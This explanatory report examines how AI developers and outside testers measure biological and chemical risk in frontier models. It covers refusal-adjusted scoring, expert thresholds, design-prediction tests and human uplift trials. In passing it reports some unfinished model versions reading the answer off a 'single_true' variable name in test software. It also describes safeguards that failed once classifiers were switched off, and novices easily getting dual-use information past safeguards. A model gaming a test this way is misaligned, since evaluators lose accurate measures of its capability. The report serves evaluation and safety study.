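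OpenAI: (*c* + *r*) / *n*

SecureBio: *c* / (*n* − *r*)

Astra's result on the tacit-knowledge set shows how the two methods differ. If its score of 63.33% on 60 questions came from a single run, it answered 38 correctly. OpenAI's method counts refusals as correct, so the adjusted score of 90%, or 54 out of 60, would mean that Astra refused 16 questions and got six wrong. SecureBio's method excludes refusals, which would give 38 out of 44, or 86%. The actual counts are probably less tidy, because OpenAI scores this set by the consensus of 32 attempts, at least for the smaller GPT-6 models.

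Each method rests on a different assumption about the 16 refused questions. OpenAI assumes Astra knew all the answers, which gives the highest possible score. SecureBio assumes it would have done as well on these questions as on the others. If it knew none of the answers, the raw score of 63% would be right. Astra needed 48 correct answers to reach the 80% threshold, so it would have had to know 10 of the 16. Since it got 38 of the other 44 right, it probably knew that many, unless the refused questions were much harder.

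On the other three tests, the choice of method does not change whether Astra's score is above or below the threshold. If refusals explain the whole gap between OpenAI's raw and adjusted scores, excluding them would give Astra about 60% on the VCT, 43% on ProtocolQA and 57% on TroubleshootingBench.

Under OpenAI's method, a model's score can rise when only its refusals have changed, which can mislead readers who compare models over time. Suppose a model that never refuses gets 45 of 60 questions right, or 75%. The developer then trains it to refuse 16 of them, 12 it would have got right and 4 it would have got wrong. It now has 33 correct answers and 16 refusals, so its adjusted score is 49/60, or 82%, which crosses an 80% threshold even though the model has learned nothing new. SecureBio's method still gives 75%. OpenAI warns readers about this effect and attributes the very large jumps in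 some of Astra's reported scores mostly to safety training.

SecureBio's method is unreliable when a model refuses nearly every question. SecureBio reports that on a test of work with human pathogens, Anthropic's Claude Opus 4 had a higher corrected score than GPT-5.5 despite refusing more than 90% of the questions. If a model answers only 10 of 100 questions and gets 7 right, its corrected score is 70%, and one more mistake would lower it to 60%. OpenAI's method would give the same model 97%. Neither score is good evidence of how the model would do on the other 90 questions. On its charts, SecureBio fades the data points for models that refuse more than a quarter of a test and adds a warning sign for those that refuse more than 90% of the human-pathogen test.

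Testers also have to decide what counts as a refusal. In some of SecureBio's longer computer tasks, GPT-5.5 wrote that it could not help and then completed part or all of the work anyway. SecureBio excluded those attempts from the corrected score, even when the model had earned some credit. This makes the score a cleaner measure of ability, but it leaves out cases in which a user would have received help.

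A helpful-only model, used to avoid refusals, may be weaker than the ordinary version. When SecureBio tested GPT-5's reasoning model in July 2025, the ordinary version scored 41.4% on the VCT and the helpful-only version 37.7%, according to OpenAI's GPT-5 system card. On the human-pathogen test, the scores were 53.7% and 42.9%. Refusals were rare or absent on these tests, so they cannot explain the difference. Some of it may be because the two versions dated from different points in July.

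### What SecureBio found with its own sets

SecureBio runs three other question sets besides the VCT. The Molecular Biology Capabilities Test covers methods that a panel of experts considered essential in any molecular biology laboratory. The Human Pathogen Capabilities Test covers practical work with viruses that experts considered especially open to misuse. World Class Bio has 96 open-ended questions about knowledge that only a few specialists have. A grader checks each answer for points it must include and errors it must avoid.

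The scores below come from OpenAI's cards for GPT-5 and Astra, and from SecureBio's reports on GPT-5.5 and GPT-5.6 Sol. SecureBio tested pre-release versions, and Astra's scores leave out refused questions.

| Model | Virology (VCT) | Molecular biology | Human pathogens | World Class Bio |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Human experts | 22.6% | 32.4% | 30.8% | – |
| GPT-5 (reasoning model) | 41.4% | 48.0% | 53.7% | 47.6% |
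| GPT-5.5 | 52.0% | 56.2% | 64.7% | 53.2% |
| GPT-5.6 Sol | about 54% | about 60% | 66.5% | about 68% |
| GPT-6 Astra | 57.8% | – | 65.9% | 61.6% |

All of these models scored well above the human averages. The VCT score rose by 16 points from GPT-5 to Astra, which came a little over a year later. Progress on the other tests was less even. Scores on the human-pathogen test have barely changed since GPT-5.5, and Astra scored six points lower than GPT-5.6 Sol on World Class Bio. SecureBio also gave Astra a second version of the VCT, and it scored 57.7%, almost the same as on the first.

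Small differences between these figures deserve little weight. SecureBio says that GPT-5.6 Sol beat GPT-5.5 on World Class Bio by about nine points, which implies roughly 59% for GPT-5.5. SecureBio had earlier reported 53.2% for the pre-release version of GPT-5.5. The later comparison may use the released model or different settings, but a gap of about six points could account for most of the progress from one model to the next.

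SecureBio reports that GPT-5.6 Sol scored above every human expert on all four sets. Experts usually answer only some of the questions, so SecureBio compares each expert with a model on the questions that expert answered. When the VCT came out in 2025, o3 beat 94% of the virologists this way, according to *AIs are expert level at many virology skills*. A year later, GPT-5.5 beat all of them. The comparison is less reliable when a person answered few questions. For example, SecureBio notes in a caption that one specialist outscored GPT-5.5 on World Class Bio after answering two questions in their own field.

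### Leaked questions, saturated tests and few experts

A model may do well on a test because it saw the questions during training, which is called contamination. OpenAI and Gryphon Scientific have never published the tacit-knowledge set, and the procedures in TroubleshootingBench are not available online. ProtocolQA is more prone to contamination because it uses published protocols. But contamination normally raises scores, so it can't explain why Astra fell short on that test.

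A model with web access could also look up the answers during a test. When OpenAI ran ProtocolQA on models that could browse, it blocked a list of websites and used a classifier to flag possible cheating. Staff then read every flagged attempt.

SecureBio keeps some questions entirely private and checks whether models do worse on them than on the questions it shares, which would suggest that the shared ones had leaked. Its tests also contain canary strings, which are unique pieces of text that make a leaked copy easier to find. Companies are not allowed to train on the questions, don't receive the answers to the private tests, and see only summary scores, so they cannot tune a model to particular questions.

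Secrecy makes the tests harder for outsiders to judge. Reed and colleagues compared the 2025 reports on OpenAI's o3, Anthropic's Claude Opus 4 and Google DeepMind's Gemini 2.5 Pro with a published checklist for such reports. None of the reports included an example question. Anthropic used a private set of 33 questions on biological weapons, but readers could not tell whether these required isolated facts or planning and reasoning. Reed and colleagues suggest that developers publish one example with the dangerous details removed. The Gemini report also omitted human scores. When Reed and colleagues added them, Gemini scored higher than the experts on three tests and roughly the same on the other three.

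OpenAI thinks the tacit-knowledge set may already be saturated and TroubleshootingBench may be close, and is considering retiring both. At an adjusted 90%, the tacit-knowledge set has little room left. TroubleshootingBench is less obvious because Astra's scores are 48% and 63%, but a test can stop separating models well below 100% if some questions are ambiguous or the answer key has errors. The single-answer VCT had also stopped separating models, with o1 and o3 tied at 59%. Counting how many experts a model outscores also can't separate models that outscore every expert who took the test.

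If OpenAI retires both tests, it will have two left for the High level, and Astra is above the threshold on one and below it on the other. OpenAI would need new questions that are hard for the best models and still relevant to what a novice needs. These requirements may conflict because a question that a current model can't answer may cover knowledge so rare that a novice would never need it.

The sets are also small. On a test with 60 questions, each question is worth 1.7 percentage points. GPT-6 Sol, released after Astra, scored 79.2% on the tacit-knowledge set, less than one question short of the threshold, but OpenAI treats the model as High anyway. If the questions are a random sample of all possible questions, a score near 80% on 60 questions has a margin of error of about 10 points either way. The margin is about nine points for ProtocolQA, eight for TroubleshootingBench and five for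 the VCT. The TroubleshootingBench margin is probably larger than that, because its questions come in groups of three about the same procedure, and a model that misunderstands the procedure may miss all three.

Astra's adjusted score on ProtocolQA is 8.6 points below the threshold, which is within that margin. The comparison is somewhat more reliable than the margin suggests, because the experts worked from the same questions and an unlucky selection would have affected both them and Astra. The published error ranges do not resolve the uncertainty from the choice of questions. OpenAI explains in its GPT-5 card that its confidence intervals capture variation between repeated attempts at the same questions and may be too narrow for small sets. SecureBio's range of plus or minus 0.3 points for GPT-5.5 on the VCT is also far too small to account for question choice.

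The thresholds also have margins of error. With 12 experts, the 80th percentile depends mostly on the third- and fourth-best scores. A random sample of 12 has about a 7% chance of including nobody from the top fifth of the profession (0.8^12), which would make the threshold too low. The chance falls to about 1% with 19 experts and is negligible with 36. TroubleshootingBench, which used 12, therefore has the least certain threshold of the three that use the 80th percentile. But Astra's raw score was 12 points above it, so the result would change only if the threshold were too low by at least that much.

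### Why biology stands in for chemistry

In both the Astra and GPT-5 cards, the only reason OpenAI gives for putting biological tests first is that biological threats are more severe. A chemical harms only the people it reaches, but a contagious organism can also spread from those people to others far from where it was released.

Severity is a sensible reason to spend more testing time on biology, but it does not justify OpenAI's use of biology results as indicators for the whole category. That would require evidence that models' abilities in biology and chemistry rise together. They may well, since a model that reasons better usually improves in many subjects at once. But scores on even two biology tests can move in opposite directions. Compared with GPT-5.6 Sol, Astra gained almost four points on SecureBio's virology test and lost six on World Class Bio. A biology score is likely to be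 an even less reliable guide to chemistry than to other biology scores.

Developers have reported few chemical question sets. Reed and colleagues list 12 sets and groups of tasks in the three 2025 reports and describe only WMDP, which Google DeepMind ran on Gemini 2.5 Pro, as covering chemistry. All ten tests in OpenAI's overview for Astra and all four of SecureBio's question sets concern biology. OpenAI's card for GPT-5.5 has a section on improvement in biochemistry knowledge over GPT-5.4, but biochemistry overlaps only partly with the chemistry of weapons.

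Published chemistry tests therefore still measure recall, while biology tests have moved beyond it. These reports describe no chemistry equivalent of the VCT or TroubleshootingBench, in which working chemists would write questions about failed experiments and other chemists would set a baseline. A virologist's tacit knowledge is largely about keeping cells and viruses alive, while a chemist's is about why a reaction yields too little, how to purify the product and what changes in a larger batch. A model could be much better at one than the other, and none of OpenAI's four tests would detect the difference.

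For Astra, the gap makes little difference at the High level, because OpenAI already treats the model as High for the whole category. It would matter for a model that was strong in chemistry but fell below all the biology thresholds, since none of these tests would flag it. The gap already matters at the Critical level, where OpenAI's tests are all biology design tasks. Astra's scores on those tasks are evidence about its ability to help an expert develop a new biological threat, but they don't show whether it could help develop a chemical one.

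## Tests of biological design with helpful-only models

Every question in a troubleshooting set has an answer that some expert already knows. OpenAI's Critical level and Anthropic's CB-2 mainly concern novel threats, for which nobody can write an answer key in advance. The only way to check a model's design for a dangerous organism would be to build the organism, which would create the danger the developer wants to prevent.

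Developers instead use unpublished results from experiments on harmless systems. They give the model part of the data and ask it to predict the rest, or to propose new sequences for the data's owner to score. The model can't have memorised the results in training or find them online, so it can do well only by working out what determines them.

### What OpenAI's four tests ask for

OpenAI used four such tests to judge whether GPT-6 Astra had reached the Critical level. In each test, OpenAI compared the model's predictions with laboratory measurements.

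One test uses adeno-associated virus (AAV), which gene therapies use to carry genes into cells. Altered versions of its protein shell differ in how well they package genes. Dyno Therapeutics, which works on these shells, developed the test. The model receives 5,000 sequences with their measured packaging rates and numerical descriptions of them from a protein language model (a program that learns from protein sequences much as a chatbot learns from text). It can run code and search the web, and it must predict the rates for another 1,100 sequences. The score is a rank correlation, which is 1 for a perfect ordering and about 0 for a random one. A simple method based on ESM-2, a freely available protein language model, scores 0.288. Astra scored 0.528, below the threshold of 0.600.

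The SHP2 test is named after a well-studied human protein. Velocity Bio, a company that runs laboratory tests for drug discovery, measured how 411 changes to single amino acids (the building blocks of proteins) affected what SHP2 does. The model sees about half of the measurements and predicts the rest. OpenAI scores the predictions with a statistic called *R*²:

*R*² = 1 − (sum of squared prediction errors) / (sum of squared deviations from the average)

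Guessing the average for every variant would score 0, and perfect predictions would score 1. Astra averaged 0.40 across three sets of measurements, below the threshold of 0.60, so its squared errors were about 40% smaller than if it had always guessed the average.

For the cell-entry test, an academic collaborator supplied measurements of how well the spike proteins of three bat coronaviruses worked with ACE2 from 35 mammals. ACE2 is the protein these viruses use to enter cells. The experiment used stand-in viruses that could not reproduce, and it introduced no new mutations. The model predicts and ranks the results it has not seen. Astra's best composite score was 0.45, below the threshold of 0.75.

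The fourth test covers 30 days in which phages (viruses that infect bacteria) and plasmids (small pieces of DNA that bacteria carry) evolved together. At each checkpoint, the model receives the mutations so far and estimates how likely every possible mutation is to appear later. The score is a negative log-likelihood, which penalizes low probabilities for mutations that did appear, so lower is better. Astra's best score was 12.58, worse than the threshold of 9.40. If OpenAI averages the penalty over mutations and uses natural logarithms, the threshold corresponds to a typical probability of about 1 in 12,000 for the mutations that appeared, and Astra's score corresponds to about 1 in 290,000.

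The table gives OpenAI's results for three models. Where OpenAI tested both the ordinary version of Astra and a helpful-only version, the table gives the better score.

| Test | Threshold | GPT-5.6 Sol | GPT-6 Astra | GPT-6 Sol |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| AAV packaging (rank correlation) | 0.600 | 0.529 | 0.528 | 0.534 |
| SHP2 function (*R*²) | 0.60 | 0.30 | 0.40 | 0.273 |
| Coronavirus cell entry (composite) | 0.75 | 0.43 | 0.45 | 0.463 |
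| Phage–plasmid co-evolution (lower is better) | 9.40 | 11.35 | 12.58 | 12.9 |

No model crossed a threshold, and Astra was not clearly better than its predecessor. It scored higher on SHP2, about the same on AAV packaging and cell entry, and lower on phage evolution. GPT-6 Sol, a smaller model, scored slightly higher than Astra on two of the four tests.

OpenAI did not run the design tests on GPT-6 Luna because Luna had scored below GPT-5.6 Sol on all the troubleshooting tests. This shortcut is open to doubt, since Astra beat GPT-5.6 Sol at virology troubleshooting but lost to it on phage evolution. A model's rank on troubleshooting tests may not match its rank on design tests.

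OpenAI has since assessed a newer flagship for Critical capability in its *GPT-6.2 System Card* (November 2026). A blog review of the card, *GPT-6.2 Astra and Sol*, quotes OpenAI's biology and chemistry rating, which is still High, and describes "net small progress" on the Critical tests.

### Why testers use a helpful-only model

The Critical tests concern subjects that OpenAI has trained its models to refuse. In a set of questions, testers can count refusals as correct or exclude them. Neither works on a task that asks for one long list of predictions, because excluding a refusal would leave nothing to score and counting it as correct would give a perfect score. OpenAI therefore also tests a version of the model without refusal training.

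A later release suggests how far off a correction for refusals can be. GPT-Rosalind-6, a biology model that OpenAI offers only to approved organisations, has the same weights (the numbers that determine how a model works) as Astra but refuses less. According to Infobae's *OpenAI lanzó una IA para biología que responde más consultas de riesgo* (2026), it refused 9.4% of the questions in OpenAI's tacit-knowledge set, compared with 29.2% for Astra. Its raw score was 78.3%, 15 points above Astra's. When OpenAI counted refusals as correct, Rosalind scored 85% and Astra 90%. Because the two models have the same underlying knowledge, Astra's adjusted score was probably at least a few points too high.

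Removing the refusals made little difference on the design tests. Astra's helpful-only version did slightly better than the ordinary one on cell entry (0.45 against 0.42) and phage evolution (12.58 against 13.13), but worse on SHP2 (0.35 against 0.40). Gaps this small could come from chance variation between runs or differences in training. To be cautious, OpenAI uses whichever score is closer to the threshold.

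Outside testers also learn more from several versions of a model than from one. In its *GPT-6.2 Astra Pre-Release Testing Report* (2026), the nonprofit SecureBio describes testing the same underlying model with different safeguards. With the full production safeguards, the model refused every request in a test on evading the screening of DNA orders. With the outer classifiers switched off, an early version rarely refused. After SecureBio reported this, OpenAI supplied an updated version that refused every request. Testers with access only to the finished product would have seen only refusals and missed the weakness.

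### Where the thresholds come from

OpenAI based the High thresholds for its troubleshooting tests on scientists' answers to those tests, but it relies mostly on judgement for the Critical level. It surveyed 14 outside experts about the three newest tests and combined their views with rounds of internal discussion. It set the AAV threshold with guidance from experts inside and outside the company. OpenAI calls all four thresholds preliminary and expects to change them.

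The experts had to judge how well a model must predict the behaviour of SHP2 before it could seriously help someone design a pathogen. No experiment has linked performance on this task to that kind of help. Astra scored 0.40, below the threshold of 0.60 at which the experts would start to worry, but they could have set that threshold too high or too low.

The phage threshold has a firmer basis because OpenAI also drew on a statistical method that predicts mutations from those that recurred in other runs of the experiment. The threshold is probably demanding, since the model gets only the mutations observed so far in the run it is predicting.

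Scores from different tests aren't comparable, even when the numbers look the same. The SHP2 threshold is an *R*² of 0.60, which requires a correlation of at least 0.77 between predictions and measurements, so it is stricter than the AAV threshold, which is a correlation of 0.600. Measurement error also means that even perfect knowledge of the biology would not produce a perfect score. On the AAV test, three models scored within 0.006 of each other, which could mean that they have similar abilities or that they are all close to the highest score that measurement error allows. Measuring the same variants repeatedly would show how large the error is and help to tell these explanations apart.

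### How two earlier tests failed

OpenAI retired two design tests after running them on Astra one last time. It had based their thresholds on a survey of 20 experts and the judgement of its own specialists.

In the protein-binding test, the model received five similar candidate proteins and had to find the ones that would attach to a given target. OpenAI chose candidates that all scored highly in AlphaFold 2, a program that predicts protein structures, so the model couldn't simply pick the one with the best score. Exactly one candidate was always correct, but OpenAI didn't tell the model this. OpenAI's researchers found in the transcripts that some unfinished versions of Astra had worked it out from a variable name in the test software that included "single_true".

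Five candidates can form 31 non-empty sets, so a model that guesses a set at random has about a 3% chance of being exactly right. That hint, that only one candidate is correct, raises the chance to 20%, two-thirds of the 30% threshold, even for a model with no knowledge of proteins. Astra's final score was 0.0%, compared with 7.6% for GPT-5.6 Sol. A model that named one candidate at random each time would score higher than Astra did, so Astra's score may reflect how many candidates it named more than its knowledge of binding.

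In the other retired test, which was about design, the model had to start from 3,000 random letters of DNA and produce a sequence that would bind strongly to one of 11 proteins that control genes. OpenAI compared each result with a design from Ledidi, a free program, and set the threshold at winning 90% of 550 comparisons. Astra won 62 (11.27%).

OpenAI decided the winners with other AI models, mainly from a family called BPNet, which estimate how strongly a sequence would bind. Nobody checked the designs in a laboratory. A better score on this test could therefore come from better biology or from exploiting BPNet's errors, and the score alone doesn't show which. OpenAI expected the two to become harder to tell apart as models improved.

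The new tests avoid this problem because OpenAI scores them against real measurements. They could still contain accidental hints, since the model works with files and software in several of them, and reading what the model did may be the only way to find out.

Anthropic also had a scoring problem, on a test of whether models can evade DNA screening. Claude Opus 4.8, released in May 2026, appeared to succeed for seven of ten pathogens, while the generally stronger Claude Mythos Preview succeeded for none. Anthropic believes the automatic grader wrongly penalised a reasonable approach by Mythos Preview. The company doesn't use this test to decide whether a model has crossed a threshold.

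### Anthropic's RNA design task and its computing budget

Dyno also built a design test for Anthropic. The model receives a small set of RNA sequences, with a measurement of how well each performs an unspecified function. It has to predict how well other sequences perform that function, then propose new ones that do better. It gets almost no information about where the sequences come from, so it has to find the pattern in the data.

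The task has a human baseline, which OpenAI's Critical thresholds lack. Since 2018, Dyno has given it to 57 people from the top of the US job market for machine learning in biology and told them to spend no more than two to three hours on it. Anthropic gives each model eight attempts, with two hours of tool use, a graphics chip and one million tokens (the word fragments that a model reads and writes). Anthropic considers a result notable if the model's average score beats the 75th percentile of the human participants, and uses the best human score as a second benchmark.

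Opus 4.8's predictions were better than those of 90% of the people, with a rank correlation of 0.786, but its designs did not reach the 75th percentile. A measure that Anthropic added later may help to explain the gap. Among the best 5% of sequences, the correlation between Opus 4.8's predictions and the true values was −0.029, no better than chance. The model could tell good sequences from bad ones but could not identify the best among the good, which a designer needs to do. Mythos Preview, whose designs scored higher, had a correlation of 0.214 on the same measure.

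Outside reviewers of a later Anthropic model, Claude Mythos 5.1, objected that the token budget was too small for a fair comparison with humans. They priced a million tokens at about $50 and a comparable scientist's time at roughly $150 to $250 an hour, and estimated that the humans had 2 to 10 times the model's resources. At those rates, two to three hours of a scientist's time costs $300 to $750, or 6 to 15 times as much as the tokens, so the reviewers may also have allowed for other costs. They asked Anthropic to raise the budget, show how scores change as it grows, or justify the current level. They still agreed that Mythos 5.1 was unlikely to have reached CB-2.

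Cost is a debatable measure of fairness, since a model can read and write code much faster than a person. But the objection is still strong, because the test is useful mainly when a model fails, and a failure is reassuring only if the model had enough resources to show what it could do. A good score proves little, since Anthropic calls the task "necessary but insufficient" evidence of an ability to design novel sequences. The team in Anthropic's example of a CB-2 threat has millions of dollars, so it would not be limited to $50.

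Anthropic has tried a larger budget of 24 hours and two million tokens, while also giving the model reports from eight earlier attempts by Mythos Preview. Both Mythos Preview and Opus 4.8 benefited, although Opus 4.8's predictions across all the sequences were better without the extra help. Because Anthropic changed the budget and the information together, the result doesn't show how much the budget mattered.

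Test settings can affect simpler tests too. Infobae reported that in October OpenAI lowered Astra's published score on SecureBio's World Class Bio from 61.6% to 59.2%. Astra had been able to search the web during the test, unlike the models in the comparison.

Anthropic's version of the AAV test also shows how much a model's result depends on the benchmark. The models receive no measured examples and have no internet access. The score is the chance that a model ranks a shell that packages properly above one that doesn't, so random guessing gives 0.5. Opus 4.8 scored 0.798. Anthropic's benchmark is the score of a simple ESM-2 method, and every model from Opus 4.6 onward beat it. OpenAI set the threshold for its own version at about twice the ESM-2 score, and its models fell short. The two companies' results therefore don't show that Claude is better than GPT at predicting how these shells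 behave.

Opus 4.8 did worse when Anthropic offered it public data to train on, scoring between 0.746 and 0.783 depending on the data. Anthropic takes this as a sign that its models still struggle with open-ended scientific work, where they have to decide what will help.

### SecureBio's longer tasks

SecureBio tests models as agents, which use software tools to work through a task in many steps. In one test, ReproBAIT, the agent reads papers describing biological AI models and tries to rebuild those models. OpenAI reports that Astra's helpful-only version reached 83% of the published performance across six tasks, up from 69% for GPT-5.6 Sol. On a separate protein-design task, both versions of Astra that SecureBio tested produced "designable" proteins within the time and computing limits, which no earlier model SecureBio tested had done.

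These gains are larger than most of the gains on OpenAI's own design tests, possibly because rebuilding a published model depends heavily on programming, which Astra is good at, while the Critical tests require biological judgement that existing software may not provide. Astra's programming skill could still matter for design, because an agent that can build and run specialised biological models does not have to make every prediction itself.

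SecureBio found mixed changes across its benchmarks for GPT-6.2 Astra and no distinct jump in biological ability. On SecureBio's advanced test of screening evasion, Astra's helpful-only version averaged 0.728, almost the same as the 0.726 for the helpful-only version of GPT-5.6 Sol. Astra did produce the first answer to receive full marks on both of the test's criteria, but SecureBio's experts doubted that the answer was efficient or reliable enough to work in practice.

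### How well the proxies stand for the real capability

OpenAI acknowledges that its tests differ from a real threat. SHP2 is a human protein, the phages infect only bacteria, and the coronavirus experiment tested existing spike proteins without changing them. OpenAI argues that these tasks require some of the same skills as dangerous design but are easier. A model that does poorly when given half of the SHP2 results is unlikely to do well on an open-ended problem with no such data.

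This argument works only if the easier task is a step towards the harder one. All four tests require predictions, and since OpenAI retired the DNA test, none of them requires the model to design anything. Anthropic's RNA results show that skill at prediction does not guarantee equal skill at design, since Opus 4.8 predicted better than most of the human specialists but did not match the best of them at design. A model might also predict poorly but be good at choosing experiments and learning from the results.

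The tests also measure the model working alone, but one part of the Critical definition is about a model helping an expert. An expert could notice the model's mistakes and supply the judgement it lacks, so the pair might do much better than the model does alone. A high-scoring model might also add little for an expert who already has software that makes the same predictions.

OpenAI names creative ideas as a separate bottleneck for experts, which the four tests were not built to measure. Turner (2026), in *Biosecurity Evals in the GPT-6.2 System Card*, reports that the card describes some early attempts to measure it. Bio-Probe, which uses 21 unpublished results from seven academics, has a model estimate the chance that an experiment will support a hypothesis. EUREKA-Bench has it invent new methods for prediction problems in biology, and scores accuracy and novelty separately. OpenAI also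 asked two experts in pandemic science to try to draw out dangerous ideas from a version of GPT-6.2 Astra without safeguards, and they found the model weak at open-ended thinking about new threats.

Another part of the Critical definition covers a model that completes the whole process without human help. Sequitur Research has used a simulated laboratory to test some of the skills this would require. GPT-6.2 Astra had to plan and carry out weeks of work on three harmless organisms, including operating the instruments and recovering from mistakes, with no guidance once it had started. OpenAI has not yet decided what score on this test would cause concern.

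## Trials with people and testing by experts

Question sets and design tasks test a model working alone, but the companies' thresholds mostly concern what a person can do with a model's help. That person may ask the wrong question, miss mistakes in the answer or lack the skill to act on it. To study this, developers and outside researchers run uplift trials, in which some people work with a model and others without one, and hire experts to use the model and judge how much it would help.

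### How an uplift trial works

Researchers recruit people with the relevant level of skill and randomly assign them to two groups. The control group can use only the internet, and the other group can use the internet and a model. Both groups get the same tasks and amount of time. Graders score the results without knowing who had the model, so their opinions of AI can't influence the marks. The difference between the groups' scores is an estimate of uplift.

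Without random assignment, the people who chose to use a model might also be more motivated. Blind scoring doesn't remove every bias, because participants know which group they are in, and a grader may recognise a chatbot's style in a written answer.

A gap between the groups can also arise by chance. In the earlier beer example, 40 of 100 beginners succeeded without a chatbot and 45 of 100 with one. If the chatbot made no difference, a gap of five or more in its favour would turn up in about a quarter of such trials. Researchers usually call a gap statistically significant only if chance alone would produce a gap at least that large less than 5% of the time. A trial's power is its probability of getting a significant result when the uplift is real. A trial with low power often misses a real effect, so a result that isn't significant doesn't show that the chatbot made no difference.

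Graders can check whether a laboratory experiment worked, but many trials end with a written plan, which graders mark against a list of points. A cake recipe with nine of its ten steps correct might earn 90% of the marks and still be useless if it leaves out the baking. Higher marks therefore don't translate directly into a higher chance of success.

### OpenAI's study of GPT-4

OpenAI's *Building an early warning system for LLM-aided biological threat creation* (2024) reports a trial with 100 participants, the largest of its kind to OpenAI's knowledge. Fifty were biologists with PhDs and professional laboratory experience, and 50 were students who had taken at least one university biology course. OpenAI randomly assigned half of each group to use GPT-4 and the internet, and the other half to use only the internet. Everyone completed five written research tasks, one for each of OpenAI's stages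 of threat creation, in a supervised session of up to five hours. A specialist from Gryphon Scientific scored the answers blind, and a second expert confirmed the scores.

With GPT-4, average accuracy rose by 0.88 points out of 10 for experts and 0.25 for students. Completeness rose by 0.82 points for experts and 0.41 for students. None of these gains was statistically significant, and GPT-4 did not make anyone faster. OpenAI concluded that GPT-4 gave "at most a mild uplift".

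That wording is a little stronger than the data support. A trial with 25 people in each group has an 80% chance of detecting a difference only if the difference is at least about 0.8 standard deviations, which is large by the usual conventions. OpenAI acknowledged that its study could detect only very large effects, so the study couldn't rule out a moderate one. It also said it did not know how large an increase in scores would be meaningful.

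The experts seem to have gained more than the students, but OpenAI had given only the experts a research version of GPT-4 that didn't refuse dangerous questions. The students' smaller gain may reflect refusals as much as inexperience. The gain in completeness is also hard to interpret because models write long, detailed answers, while people who search the web often don't write down everything they find.

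GPT-4 could not browse the web or run code in the study, so the scores say little about current models.

### Anthropic's planning trials

In 2025, Anthropic ran trials in which novices wrote plans for acquiring a biological weapon but did not build anything. In early results, novices with a model did somewhat better than those without, but even the best plan contained mistakes that would have made it fail. *LLM Novice Uplift on Dual-Use, In Silico Biology Tasks* (Zhang, Knight and colleagues, 2026) describes the uplift in the trials with Claude 3.7 and Claude 4 as notable and reports that it contributed to Anthropic's decision to put Claude Opus 4 under stricter protection.

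Zhang and colleagues also point out that earlier uplift studies had as few as 8 to 10 participants. In a group of eight, one unusually able person who scores 40 points above the rest raises the group's average by five points. Such a small trial can justify precaution, since unnecessary safeguards do less harm than a missed danger, but it gives only a rough idea of how much a model helps.

Anthropic later ran trials with biologists who had PhDs. In one trial, which used a written virology task, people with Claude Opus 4.5 scored 1.97 times as high as people with only the internet. For Claude Mythos Preview, Anthropic ran one trial on virology protocols and another on a catastrophic biology scenario. In a comparison of 33 people, those with a model averaged 0.64 of the available marks and those without one averaged 0.37. The difference was statistically significant, but the graders did not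 consider any plan fully workable.

The Mythos Preview figures amount to an uplift of 27 percentage points, or 1.7 times. That ratio is lower than the 1.97 for Opus 4.5, but this doesn't show that Mythos Preview helped less, because the ratio depends heavily on how well the control group does. If the control group scores 0.37, even perfect scores in the group using the model would give a ratio of only 2.7.

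### Novices at a computer

OpenAI listed seven biology and chemistry evaluations for ChatGPT agent, none of which was a controlled trial with novices. OpenAI asked experts who had used the agent to estimate how much it would help a beginner.

Zhang and colleagues recruited 57 novices for a trial of models from the first half of 2025, including OpenAI's o3, Gemini 2.5 Pro and Claude Opus 4. Ten participants came from fields such as philosophy and English, and alternated between working with models and without them. The other 47 had backgrounds in science or engineering and could program, and most did a single longer task, either with models or without them. The eight sets of tasks included SecureBio's questions on virology and human pathogens, and participants had up to 13 hours for the longest.

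Novices with models were 4.16 times as accurate as those without (95% confidence interval 2.63 to 6.87). Experts working without models had scores on four of the task sets, and the novices with models beat them on three. This was partly because the experts had only 15 to 30 minutes per question. The models often did better alone than the novices did with them, so some novices must have failed to ask for the right answer or to recognise it.

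The models had safeguards, but 89.6% of participants reported little difficulty getting information with both peaceful and dangerous uses. Newer safeguards may be harder to get past.

These results are good evidence that novices can get written knowledge from a model, but they don't show whether novices could use it in a laboratory.

### The laboratory trial

*Measuring Mid-2025 LLM-Assistance on Novice Performance in Biology* (Hong, Kleinman and colleagues, 2026) reports a trial of what novices can do with real equipment. The trial ran for eight weeks in the summer of 2025 with 153 people who had minimal laboratory experience, most of them undergraduates. In *Does frontier AI enhance novices in molecular biology?*, Active Site, the organisation behind the trial, describes it as the largest and longest in-person randomised trial of AI in biology.

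The researchers randomly assigned 77 people to use models from OpenAI, Anthropic and Google DeepMind alongside the internet, and 76 to use only the internet. They switched off the models' safety classifiers. Before the assignment, everyone had four hours of training in how to use such models. Participants then worked alone in up to 39 four-hour sessions. They received goals but no instructions, and had to work out which materials and equipment they needed.

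The five tasks imitate parts of building a virus from a known genetic sequence. To keep the trial safe, the researchers used no dangerous virus and chose materials that did not fit together across tasks, so nobody carried out the whole process. They also supplied the laboratory and materials, which a real attacker would have to obtain.

Participants submitted their samples under code numbers. Two coordinators collected them and mixed the groups together, and the staff who assessed the samples did not know who had used a model. The main measure, which the researchers had registered in advance, was the share of participants who completed all three core tasks: growing cells, assembling DNA and producing a harmless virus.

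Four people with models (5.2%) and five with only the internet (6.6%) completed all three. Chance could easily have produced this difference. On individual tasks, the group with models did better on four of the five, but none of the differences was significant. The clearest difference was in growing cells, where 68.8% of the people with models and 55.3% of the others succeeded (P = 0.059).

Among the 128 people who attended at least 35 sessions, the gap in growing cells was wider, 79.7% against 62.5%, and statistically significant. This evidence is weaker than it looks because people decided whether to keep attending after they knew their group, so the remaining participants in the two groups may no longer be comparable. The researchers also did not adjust for having tested several tasks.

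The models seem to have helped people get further even when they didn't finish a task. Hong and colleagues divided four of the tasks into 22 steps, and a larger share of the group with models completed 21 of them. Participants with models also successfully grew cells about six days sooner.

Because so few people finished the core tasks, the researchers combined the results of all five tasks in a statistical model. They estimated that access to AI makes a novice about 1.4 times as likely to succeed at a typical task of this kind. The 95% interval is 0.74 to 2.62, so AI could also make success less likely. They estimated an 85.5% probability that AI helps at all. This analysis deserves less weight than the measure they had registered, because they chose it after seeing the results and it assumes that the tasks are similar enough to inform one another.

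### What the laboratory trial could have detected

The researchers had expected many more people to succeed. The table compares the success rates they assumed when planning the trial, the forecasts from a panel of subject experts and superforecasters (people with a strong record of predicting events), and the actual results.

| Completed all three core tasks | Internet only | With models |
|---|---|---|
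| Researchers' planning assumption | 18.8% | 40.4% |
| Forecast by experts and superforecasters | 12.0% | 27.0% |
| Result | 6.6% | 5.2% |

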